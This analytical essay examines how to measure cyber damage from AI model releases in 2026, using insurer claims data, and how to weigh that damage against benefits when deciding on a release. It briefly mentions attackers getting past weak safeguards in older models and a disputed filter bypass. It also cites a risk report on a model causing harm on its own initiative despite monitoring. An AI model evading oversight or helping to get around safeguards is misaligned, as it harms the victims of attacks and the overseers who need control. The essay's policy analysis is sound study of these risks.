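On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about what the industry calls "Black October", and most reported large increases (Claims Journal, 2026, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*). The table combines some of their answers with client data from the insurance broker Marsh (Claims Journal, 2026, *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents,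 Marsh Data Shows*) and figures from two Japanese insurers (Sano, 2026, *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers*).

| Firm | What it counted in October | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks | October 2025 | tripled |
| Tokio Marine | Claim notifications | Usual level | tripled |
| Sompo | Claims | Average for the year to September | 2.5 times |
| Marsh | Client incidents, last two weeks | Last two weeks of May | 48 to 105 |
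| Kroll | Incidents | October 2025 | up 72% |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | October 2025 | up 41% |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | October 2025 | up 27% |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | October 2025 | flat |

The increase at Marsh is too large to be due to chance. If incidents arrive independently, counts of 48 and 105 imply that the underlying rate rose by a factor of about 1.6 to 3.1. But Marsh didn't say how many clients it had in each period, and a comparison of two fortnights can't rule out a seasonal effect.

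Counts from security companies also depend on how much work they can take. Sygnia turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June. A victim that calls five companies before finding help adds five to the industry's count of requests. A fully booked company can't report more incidents even if attacks increase. Sophos's incident count stayed flat, but its billable hours rose 23%.

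The severity of incidents may have risen less than their frequency. Rapid7 handled about as many severe incidents as before, and its vice president Christiaan Beek was wary of the idea that AI-assisted hackers were overwhelming defenders.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate had risen roughly eightfold, far more than the insurers' claims had. The difference could arise because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many customers to file reports, and because few small firms have insurance. Only 8.8% of small and medium-sized business owners said they had it in a 2025 survey that Sano cites.

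Governments have also said that specific attacks used AI. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the British prime minister said this about a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and Canada's government said it about attacks on its own systems. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the FBI warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October.

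In November, the insurer Coalition published *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026), a less alarming analysis based on claims from more than 110,000 policyholders. Woods (2026), in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime*, reports that the overall frequency of claims was fairly stable from 2022 through 2025. Claims for business email compromise, in which an attacker gets into an email inbox, were the exception. They became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and were still rising in 2026. Woods sees growing evidence that AI-driven automation contributed, but part of the rise happened at least six months before Fable 5 came out.

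### Why premiums fell

Cyber insurance got cheaper over the same period. In September, Moody's named cyber as one of the most significant risks to companies. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara) contrasted that warning with data from the broker Lockton, which found that average premiums fell by about 11% in 2025 although attacks became more frequent and more costly. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reported on October 6 that prices were still falling, and *US cybercrime losses hit $21bn as SMB coverage gap persists* (Rosanes, 2026) reported the same eight days later.

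Competition can lower prices while risk rises, because a premium covers more than expected claims. Suppose a policy costs $1,000, of which $600 pays for expected claims and $400 for expenses and profit. New insurers then enter the market and push the $400 down to $230. Even if expected claims rise 10% to $660, the price falls 11% to $890. An insurer that raises its price alone loses customers to rivals. This can continue until losses force some insurers to charge more or leave, a pattern that Recamara says has preceded corrections in other insurance markets.

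Some of the fall in premiums may also have been justified. At Coalition, claim frequency rose 3% in 2025 but the average loss fell 19%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Losses per policy therefore fell by about 17%, more than Lockton's premiums did, although someone counting only claims would have concluded that the damage was growing.

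Prices from 2025 can't be used to test a model that came out in June 2026. The reports from early October also came too soon to reflect that month's attacks. The bad-year probabilities that CyberCube published after the Mythos announcement can't be checked until insurers close their accounts for 2026.

### Which model caused the rise?

The NCSC found attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs an AI model through an attack. Security testers originally built these frameworks for their own work. The NCSC sees Artex most often and named five others. Attackers combined the frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, who says many groups use older models such as DeepSeek because their safeguards are easy to overcome.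 An attacker targeting a healthcare organization in Argentina asked for a way in and had one 90 minutes later.

Nobody can therefore attribute the autumn's rise to a single release. As an invented example, suppose there were 1,000 extra break-ins in October, and attackers used older open models in 700 of them and reached various hosted models through resold access in the other 300. If 100 of those 300 involved the model in question, and 80 of the 100 would have succeeded with an older model, its release caused 20 break-ins, or 2% of the rise. No public source provides the real numbers. Much of the uplift may also have come from the attack frameworks, in which case publishing a free one can do more damage than publishing a slightly better model.

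Attackers are also becoming harder to identify. Analysts told CyberScoop that hackers increasingly build new malware for each attack, so investigators can't recognize a group by its usual tools. Most insurers also aren't set up to track AI as a cause of losses, and these losses appear under labels such as cyber or product liability. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but it isn't among the top 20 causes in claims data.

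Some of the damage comes from responses to newly found flaws rather than from attacks. CyberScoop reports that recent outages in the United States appear to have resulted partly from the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. On October 21, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in the programming language PHP. A count of attacks leaves out these costs, but an estimate of release damage should include them if the release caused them.

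Reported breaches can also rise when actual breaches don't, for example if a regulator starts requiring small firms to report them. Yearly cybercrime totals can't separate this effect from a real increase. Insurance payouts come even later than reports. Tokio Marine's notifications had tripled in October, but in November the company still expected losses to stay within its plan for the year.

Comparing a recent quarter's incomplete losses with an older quarter's full losses can make a rise look like a fall. Suppose an insurer will eventually pay $10 million for attacks in the quarter before a release and $13 million for attacks in the quarter after it, but knows of only 40% of a quarter's losses three months after the quarter ends. At that point, it knows of $5.2 million in losses for the later quarter. If it compares this with the full $10 million for the earlier quarter, losses seem to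 have roughly halved after the release. The insurer should instead compare the $5.2 million with the $4 million it knew of three months after the earlier quarter ended, which gives the true rise of 30%.

### Comparing claims before and after

The simplest design compares an insurer's claim rate before a release with its rate afterward. Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) covers more than 100,000 policyholders, and 1.54% of them made a claim in 2025. An insurer with exactly 100,000 policies and that claim rate expects 1,540 claims a year. If claims arrive independently, the count typically varies by its square root, about 39, or 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the insurer needs a change of at least:

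Detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / claims expected in each period)

The 2 accounts for chance variation in both periods. For individual attack types, the table uses Coalition's 2025 rates of 0.47% for email compromise and 0.32% for ransomware.

| Claims counted | Expected per year | Detectable change, year on year | Detectable change, quarter on quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,540 | 10% | 20% |
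| Email compromise | 470 | 18% | 37% |
| Ransomware | 320 | 22% | 44% |

The increases many firms reported in October are larger than most of these thresholds, so an insurer of this size could detect them. A smaller increase could go undetected and still be very costly. For example, a 10% rise in GovAI's $200 billion baseline for businesses and the public sector would add $20 billion a year. GovAI forecasts $1 billion to $10 billion a year in added worm damage, which is at most 5% of that baseline. A large worm would be obvious in claims data, but only in the year it struck.

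These thresholds are also too low, because claim rates change for many reasons besides chance. In 2025, Coalition's rate of email compromise rose by 15% while its rate of funds transfer fraud fell by 18%. If the true overall rate is typically 5% above or below its long-run level in a given year, the smallest detectable change rises from 10% to about 22%. Adding more policies would hardly help, since even with a million it would still be about 20%.

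Changes in dollar losses are harder to detect than changes in frequency. If the standard deviation of individual losses is five times their average, which is low for cyber losses, the insurer can reliably detect a change in total losses only if it is about 50% or more. A single event can also outweigh all the other losses in the comparison. The $6 billion that hackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29 is more than 30 times the total cost of 1,540 claims at Coalition's average of $116,000.

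### Comparing exposed and less exposed firms

A second method is to check whether losses rise more after a release among firms that the new model puts at greater risk. In Coalition's ransomware cases where investigators confirmed which technology the attackers had targeted, it was a virtual private network (VPN), which employees use to connect to the company network from outside, 59% of the time. An insurer could therefore compare losses among customers that run an exposed VPN with losses among similar customers that don't.

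Suppose the claim rate rises from 2.0% to 2.8% among exposed firms, a factor of 1.4, and from 1.0% to 1.1% among the others, a factor of 1.1. Dividing 1.4 by 1.1 gives 1.27, so the release raised claims among exposed firms by about 27%, provided that the two groups' rates would otherwise have changed in proportion. This comparison cancels out trends that affect everyone, such as new reporting rules, but it is less precise. If the insurer splits its 100,000 policies into two equal groups with the same claim rate, the smallest effect it can detect over a year doubles from 10% to 20%.

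The comparison also assumes that the release doesn't affect the less exposed firms, but it probably will. The new frameworks search everything a target has on the internet, so the release may raise attacks on both groups, and the comparison would miss the increase they share. If attackers instead leave well-protected firms for easier ones, the comparison overstates the added damage, because some of the attacks have only moved from one firm to another.

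The shutdown of Fable 5 is a weak natural experiment for measuring the model's effect on losses, even though nobody could use the model from June 12 to July 1. An insurer with 100,000 policies expects only about 80 claims in 19 days, so that number would have to change by about 44% for the insurer to detect an effect. Any effect could also have appeared weeks later, because attackers take time to turn access into losses.

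### Seized tools and misuse reports

Police and incident responders sometimes recover an attacker's tools, which may contain instructions to a model, access keys or records of the model's answers. Investigators could use this evidence to identify the model, then give the same task to older models. If the older models fail at a task that the attacker's model completed, the damage from that attack counts toward the newer model's marginal damage. Anthropic ran a similar test when it had other models look for the flaws at the center of the Fable 5 dispute.

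For example, if 30 of 200 seized toolkits used the new model, and older models failed at the task in 10 of those cases, about 5% of the attacks depended on the release. That figure applies to attacks in general only if the seized toolkits are representative. Careless attackers probably leave more evidence than skilled ones, and the NCSC points out that today's frameworks are easy to detect, which future ones may not be.

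Developers of hosted models can see misuse that nobody else can. *AI misuse cases give cyber underwriters a pricing problem* (Rosanes, 2026) summarizes an Anthropic report on misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from first access to bulk data theft in two to three hours at one target. A hacktivist using stolen access keys breached at least 14 of 42 targeted organizations.

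That is a success rate of at least 33%, compared with 6.4% in SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against small firms. If that rate were typical, SaferAI's value for p would be far too low. But the hacktivist was stealing data and didn't have to encrypt anything, and Anthropic presumably reported this case because it was serious. A developer could make such reports much more useful for checking estimates by publishing results for a random sample of the misuse it detects, including failed attacks. The sample would still miss all misuse of open weights.

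### No catastrophe since June

Marcus wrote *The revenge of Claude Mythos* when Anthropic released Fable 5. The world had not ended in the two months since the Mythos announcement, and a model supposedly too dangerous to release was now on sale with added guardrails. Marcus saw a pattern of scare, hype and release going back to OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. On this reading, fears of Mythos-class models were exaggerated from the start.

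The other explanation is that the precautions worked. The public never got the unprotected model, and defenders had two months to look for flaws before anyone got the filtered one. People had feared an unfiltered release in April, and a quiet period after a filtered release is little evidence of what that would have done.

Six months without a catastrophe after a release is weak evidence about whether the model raised the risk. GovAI's median superforecaster put the yearly chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage at about 5% at baseline and 15% if many hackers could build elite exploits with an open model. The chance of six months without such a worm is then 97.5% at baseline and 92% at the higher risk. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely would now give the baseline case a 51% probability. With the median expert's figures of 12% and 41%, that probability would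 be 55%.

Attackers' behavior in the meantime is somewhat more informative. The NCSC reported that none of the weaknesses used in the autumn's attacks were new. Early patching may have closed off the new flaws, or criminals may never have needed them because old ones work well enough. Patching is less likely to be the main explanation, at least for open-source software, where maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November. The autumn's rise is evidence against the view that AI-assisted hacking was mostly hype, but it provides little evidence about how well Fable 5's filters work, because attackers largely used cheap open models.

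Most of the evidence that could distinguish between the two readings is private. Anthropic could check whether people blocked by its filters later succeeded with another model. If they did, the filters prevented little. Security companies could watch for attempts to exploit flaws that Glasswing partners had already repaired. Many such attempts against updated machines would show that early patching had prevented losses. If almost nobody tries to exploit those flaws, even on unpatched machines, the fears about them were probably exaggerated.

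## Using damage estimates to decide on a release

A developer has to decide on a release before there are any losses to check, so the decision depends on a forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would bring its users $20 billion in benefits over a year. It would probably add $5 billion of ordinary damage, mostly from small break-ins and fraud. But there is a 2% chance that it would lead to $1 trillion of damage instead. In billions of dollars:

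Expected damage = 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 24.9

Expected damage exceeds the benefits by $4.9 billion, so on this comparison the developer should hold the model back. The 2% case accounts for four-fifths of the expected damage, and without it the benefits would exceed the damage by $15 billion.

### Damage thresholds in law

California and New York define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Their definitions cover a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out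 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The California law is already in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Older summaries, such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), give New York's threshold as 100 people or $1 billion, but the legislature has since replaced that wording.

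Most of the damage that cyber estimates cover would fall outside this definition. If the $5 billion in the example came from 25,000 break-ins costing $200,000 each, no single incident would come near $1 billion. GovAI's central estimate implies that a 20% rise in cybercrime would cost $100 billion a year, which could also happen without a single qualifying incident. The trillion-dollar case might not qualify either, because if a criminal directs the model through the attack, a court could find that the model had meaningful human oversight.

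New York's law also has its own baseline. It doesn't count information from a model toward catastrophic risk if the public can get that information in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't use this exception by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers. Anthropic made a similar argument in defending Fable 5.

Neither New York's law nor California's bans a release. New York requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments when they deploy a model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, makes the same point about California, where the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. These fines are negligible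 compared with $20 billion in benefits.

The EU comes closer to a release rule. Companies that sign its Code of Practice must complete a full assessment of systemic risk two weeks before they put a model on the EU market, and may release it only if they find the risk acceptable. The European Commission was due to gain the power to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover on August 2, 2026. But the Code doesn't set an amount of damage at which risk becomes unacceptable, and each company proposes its own criteria.

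### Company thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. That amount is at least a hundred times the money threshold in the state laws. A large enough rise in everyday cybercrime could count, because the definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. In May 2026, OpenAI confirmed in a separate document on its legal duties that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

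These definitions set separate thresholds for deaths and money, which partly answers the objection that some harms have no price. The thresholds still imply a rate of exchange, though nobody seems to have chosen them with one in mind. The state laws set theirs at 50 people or $1 billion, which implies $20 million per person, although they count serious injuries as well as deaths. If OpenAI's phrase means something like 3,000 people or $300 billion, the rate is $100 million per person. American agencies commonly use about $10 million per death.

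A damage threshold describes the harm a company wants to avoid. But company frameworks usually impose duties when a model reaches a capability threshold, which is defined by what the model can do in a test. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy matched each capability level with required safeguards, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Google DeepMind's framework also uses capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels.

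A company that requires extra safeguards once a model can build exploits unaided is assuming that this ability could plausibly lead to severe harm and that lesser abilities couldn't. Estimates of release damage can test this assumed link between the two kinds of threshold. In GovAI's worm model, for example, elite exploits would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year in damage. That is far below the level OpenAI defines as severe harm, though a single bad worm could approach it.

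### Weighing damage against benefits

The simplest decision rule is to release a model if its expected benefits exceed its expected damage. Its main advantage is that it counts all the benefits and all the damage. A model's benefit to hospitals counts even if the model also helps some thieves, and a precaution isn't justified if it costs more than the harm it prevents.

Such a rule can require very expensive precautions, though people sometimes assume it favors release. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) values a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person in the United States. In most of the cases Jones modeled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified even if future generations were given no weight. Shulman and Thornley,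 in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes than occurs now.

The main trouble is that the answer can depend on a probability that nobody knows. In the example, benefits equal expected damage when:

20 = 5 × (1 − p) + 1,000 × p, so p ≈ 1.5%

At a 2% chance of disaster the release loses $4.9 billion, and at 1% it gains about $5.1 billion. No expert panel can reliably tell 1% from 2%. A figure like "$24.9 billion" suggests more precision than the inputs have.

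This is a better reason to publish the 1.5% break-even chance than to give up on numbers. Readers can't check whether the chance is exactly 2%, but they may have a view on whether it is above or below 1.5%. If every serious estimate lies between 0.01% and 0.5%, the decision is easy despite the large uncertainty, because the whole range is below 1.5%. If the estimates run from 0.2% to 5%, the net result could be anything from a gain of $13 billion to a loss of $35 billion. The estimate then shows that the decision depends on whether the chance is above 1.5%, which nobody has settled.

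Another problem arises when many developers use the same rule. If the benefits were $30 billion, this release would pass. Ten such releases with independent risks would also pass, and together they would have an 18% chance of causing at least one trillion-dollar disaster. A government that cared only about average outcomes would accept that risk, but one that doubted it could recover from such a loss could reasonably refuse.

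### Capping the chance of a very large loss

A government or company could instead forbid any release that adds more than a set amount to the chance of a very large loss, whatever the benefits. If the limit were 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500, for any loss above $100 billion, the release in the example would exceed it tenfold, even if the benefits were $200 billion.

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have long worked this way. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces today's accepted risk thresholds to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems. The paper notes that governments have not agreed on such a threshold for AI, and argues that the public should have a say in how much danger to human life is acceptable. A cap suits a public decision better than a cost-benefit total, because people can debate a limit of "1 in 500" without first agreeing on the value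 of a chatbot.

A cap also removes the temptation to inflate benefits, but it doesn't limit ordinary damage. A release with $20 billion in benefits, $60 billion in ordinary damage and a 0.1% chance of disaster would pass. So a cap has to be used alongside some comparison of ordinary damage with benefits.

The cap has the same problem with repeated releases. Ten models that each add 0.2 points together add about 2 points, the level the cap was meant to prevent. A regulator could set one limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers, but would then have to decide each developer's share. The cap makes the decision clearer, but the probability is no easier to estimate, and nobody can confirm a probability of 1 in 500 from experience in any useful time.

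### Requiring precautions once a capability appears

Release rules based on a model's capabilities avoid most of the forecasting that damage estimates require. A developer can test whether its model can take over a simulated network, but not how many criminals will want to use it. These rules also take effect before any damage occurs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels."

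A capability test can show that a model needs safeguards, but deciding whether the risk is acceptable still requires estimating the probability of harm with those safeguards in place. Tests of hacking ability also run out of hard tasks, as Epoch AI found with older benchmarks, so a capability threshold may no longer distinguish dangerous models from very dangerous ones.

Competition also pressures companies to relax the rule. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This is partly reasonable because the second release adds less damage. But the exception depends on an accurate comparison of the two models, and the company that wants to release its model makes that comparison.

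A company can also rewrite its own thresholds. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy that took effect between February and May 2026, including one that revised a threshold, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed in July. The current policy is organized around industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with the old safety levels in an appendix. Frequent revision may reflect how fast the field moves, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a change corrects a mistake or gives in to pressure. New York's law will at least require large developers to publish and justify material changes within 30 days.

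### Adding safeguards and a head start

So far the choice has been between releasing the model without safeguards and not releasing it. The next table adds safeguards and a four-month head start for defenders, and covers the same year. Every figure in it is an assumption. Safeguards block some legitimate work, so benefits fall from $20 billion to $18 billion. The head start reduces benefits by more, because most users have to wait for access. GovAI's panel expected both measures to make a large worm less likely, but disagreed widely about how much.

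| Release option | Benefits | Ordinary damage | Chance of $1 trillion | Expected damage | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | $20 billion | $5 billion | 2% | $24.9 billion | −$4.9 billion |
| With safeguards | $18 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | $8.0 billion | +$10.0 billion |
| Unprotected, after a head start | $15 billion | $3 billion | 1% | $13.0 billion | +$2.0 billion |
| With safeguards, after a head start | $13 billion | $2 billion | 0.2% | $4.0 billion | +$9.0 billion |

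A developer that weighs damage against benefits would release immediately with safeguards. The 1-in-500 cap allows only the last option, which has an expected value $1 billion lower than the best option. A capability rule requires whichever precautions the developer wrote down in advance.

If there were no disaster case, safeguards would cost nothing overall in this example, because the ordinary damage they prevent equals the benefits they block. The head start alone would cost $3 billion. A company that isn't sure whether the danger is real can therefore justify safeguards much more easily than delay. That conclusion depends on the assumed $2 billion cost of safeguards, and it doesn't apply to open weights, where users can remove the safeguards.

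In October 2025, RAND published a cost-benefit report on AI risks by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger. They approach such choices by exploring what would have to be true for a precaution's benefits to justify its cost, rather than starting with a probability of disaster. They also draw on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to describe plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more.

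Applying that approach to the table shows that safeguards with the assumed costs make the release worthwhile if they cut the chance of disaster by only a quarter, to below about 1.5%. More generally, a precaution that costs $1 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.1 percentage points. A skeptic and a pessimist can both use these break-even points without first agreeing on a forecast.

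### What it is worth to find out first

A developer can also spend time and money learning which case it is in. Suppose a perfect test existed. In the 98% of cases where the test found no disaster ahead, the developer would release the unprotected model and society would gain $15 billion. In the other 2%, it would hold the model back and nobody would gain or lose:

Value with perfect information = 0.98 × 15 + 0.02 × 0 = 14.7

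If the developer can only release the model or not, its best choice without the test is not to release, which is worth zero. The information is therefore worth up to $14.7 billion, and no test or delay that costs more is justified. Having safeguards already available makes the information less valuable, because the best choice without a test is then worth $10 billion and perfect information adds only about $4.9 billion.

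Real tests can show what a model is able to do, but not what will happen after its release. The value of such a test depends on how much of the 2% risk comes from uncertainty about the model's ability and how much from uncertainty about whether someone will misuse it. If there is a 10% chance that the model can build a devastating worm, and a 20% chance that someone uses it that way if it can, a perfect test of ability is worth $13.5 billion, because the developer can release the model in the 90% of cases where it can't build the worm. If those chances are instead 80% and 2.5%, the overall risk is still 2%, but the test is worth only $3 billion, and it would be better to study the attackers.

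Tests also make mistakes. Suppose a test catches 90% of the cases that would end in disaster and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Releasing only models that pass gives:

0.98 × 0.9 × 15 − 0.02 × 0.1 × 980 = 11.3

The net loss in a disaster is $980 billion, which is $1 trillion minus the $20 billion in benefits. If the test catches only half of the dangerous cases, its value falls to $3.4 billion. If it catches fewer than about a third, the test is worth nothing, because even a pass wouldn't justify release. A developer deciding whether to do more testing should therefore first check how often its tests miss abilities that attackers later find.

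Delay also reduces the value of a release. If testing takes three months of a year-long lead over competitors, and benefits and damage both shrink by a quarter, the value of a tested release drops from $11.3 billion to $8.5 billion, which is still well above zero. But if a rival will publish the same capability in four months, waiting loses most of its value, except for whatever defenders repair in the meantime.

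### Who gains and who pays

The $20 billion benefit estimate should include only what users gain beyond what they could do with other models, and it should cover the same period as the damage estimate. Comparing five years of benefits with nine months of damage biases the decision heavily toward release. The losses that defenders avoid can count as a benefit or as a reduction in damage, but not both.

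Benefits that a restriction prevents are real losses, even though the people who would have gained rarely know it. For example, a small firm that would have used the model to repair its software may suffer a break-in that no estimate of the restriction's harm includes. The burden of a precaution is rarely measured, but the eWeek article *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that continuous monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

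The people who gain from a model's release are often not the people who lose. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that companies and countries should judge AI by its net benefit after the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson expects damaging incidents to become routine, because complex and tightly linked systems fail in ways their designers can't foresee. The paper deliberately leaves out how benefits and costs are distributed within a country, but acknowledges that one group could receive the benefits while another bears the costs.

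That division can make a release attractive to the developer even when it harms society overall. Suppose the developer earns $6 billion of the $20 billion and pays for none of the ordinary damage. In a disaster, lawsuits would bankrupt it and wipe out its $200 billion in value, and everyone else would bear the other $800 billion in losses. The developer's expected loss is 2% of $200 billion, or $4 billion, so it expects to gain $2 billion from a release that costs society $4.9 billion. The company can reach this result honestly, by correctly counting only its own gains and losses.

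### What Anthropic published about Mythos and Fable

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it mainly cited what the model could do, including finding thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. CMS quotes Anthropic's warning that keeping catastrophic risks low "could be a major challenge if capabilities continue advancing rapidly." This reasoning follows a capability threshold, and the precaution was to give defenders a head start.

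On the same day, Anthropic published a risk report on the model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The report considers whether the model might cause harm on its own initiative while working inside an organization. It excludes intentional misuse by people, which is the risk that a release to criminals would raise. It also leaves out dangers that depend on outside use, because the model wasn't generally available.

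Anthropic's method still resembles a damage estimate without the numbers. Anthropic assesses how likely the model is to attempt something harmful, then how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Multiplying the two would give a probability, but Anthropic states the overall risk in words, as "very low, but higher than for previous models." "Very low" could fairly describe either a 1% or a 2% chance of disaster, and in the worked example the right decision differs between them. The report comes closest to giving a magnitude in a footnote, which uses an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the harm it prioritizes, but doesn't give the starting likelihood.

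For Fable 5 in June, Anthropic relied on its filters, and later on the argument that the disputed bypass added little to what other models could do. The second argument is rightly about marginal damage, but it covers only one bypass, not the whole release. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published, for either decision, a dollar estimate of the damage that general access would add.

The April decision may not have needed a damage estimate. Giving the model to defenders first kept much of the benefit, and almost any plausible estimate of the danger would have favored it over immediate open access. The June decision was closer and depended on how much harmful use would get past the filters and how much worse that use would be than what older models already allowed. If the company had published even a wide range for each, outsiders could have seen its assumptions and compared them with the attacks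 that followed in the autumn.

### Who should make the estimate

A developer that makes its own estimate can change the result through its choice of assumptions, without inventing anything. In the example, 1% and 2% are both defensible, but using 1% instead of 2% turns a loss into a gain. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* criticizes AI companies for setting weaker risk thresholds than older safety-critical industries use, and for justifying them with cost-benefit arguments. New York's law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith, so an optimistic assumption that the developer honestly holds probably wouldn't violate it.

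Independent estimates are the obvious check on a developer's own estimate. If three outside teams put the chance of disaster at 0.5%, 2% and 6%, their average is 2.8%, and a developer using 1% would have to explain why. The teams need access to the model, and preferably someone other than the developer should choose them. Anthropic's current policy has sections on selecting external reviewers and on their access, so outsiders have a role, but the company still writes the terms. Outside teams can also share the developer's blind spots, especially if they use the same tests.

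Publishing ranges would help whoever makes the estimate. A developer could give a low, central and high value for each input, along with the value at which its decision would change. Critics could then argue about one number, such as the share of attackers who get past the filters, rather than about whether the company is trustworthy. The developer would have to keep some details private because they would help attackers, but publishing a probability rarely would help them.

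The price of mandatory insurance would give outsiders a risk estimate from a company that loses money if it guesses too low. Suppose a law required $10 billion of cover against a disaster caused by the model. An insurer that put the chance of disaster at 2% would expect to pay out $200 million and would charge more than that, while one that put it at 0.2% would expect to pay out $20 million. The premium would also make a dangerous release more expensive for the developer before any disaster happened.

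But $10 billion is 1% of the loss in the example, so the policy would compensate few victims. The market may not supply even that much, since insurers have been excluding AI from ordinary corporate policies. Jackson suggests liability and insurance arrangements that reward resilience and allow for incidents too large for private insurers, and points to government support for terrorism insurance after 2001. A public guarantee would make larger cover possible, but it would also lower premiums, which were supposed to show the price of the risk.

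Insurance also pays only for losses that the law assigns to someone. The RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue and lets developers argue that somebody else was responsible. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts in three rounds in early 2025 about 11 categories of legal and policy measures, and found limited optimism about them. The experts answered before Mythos, and before any large developer had held back a model because of its hacking ability, so a new panel might answer differently.
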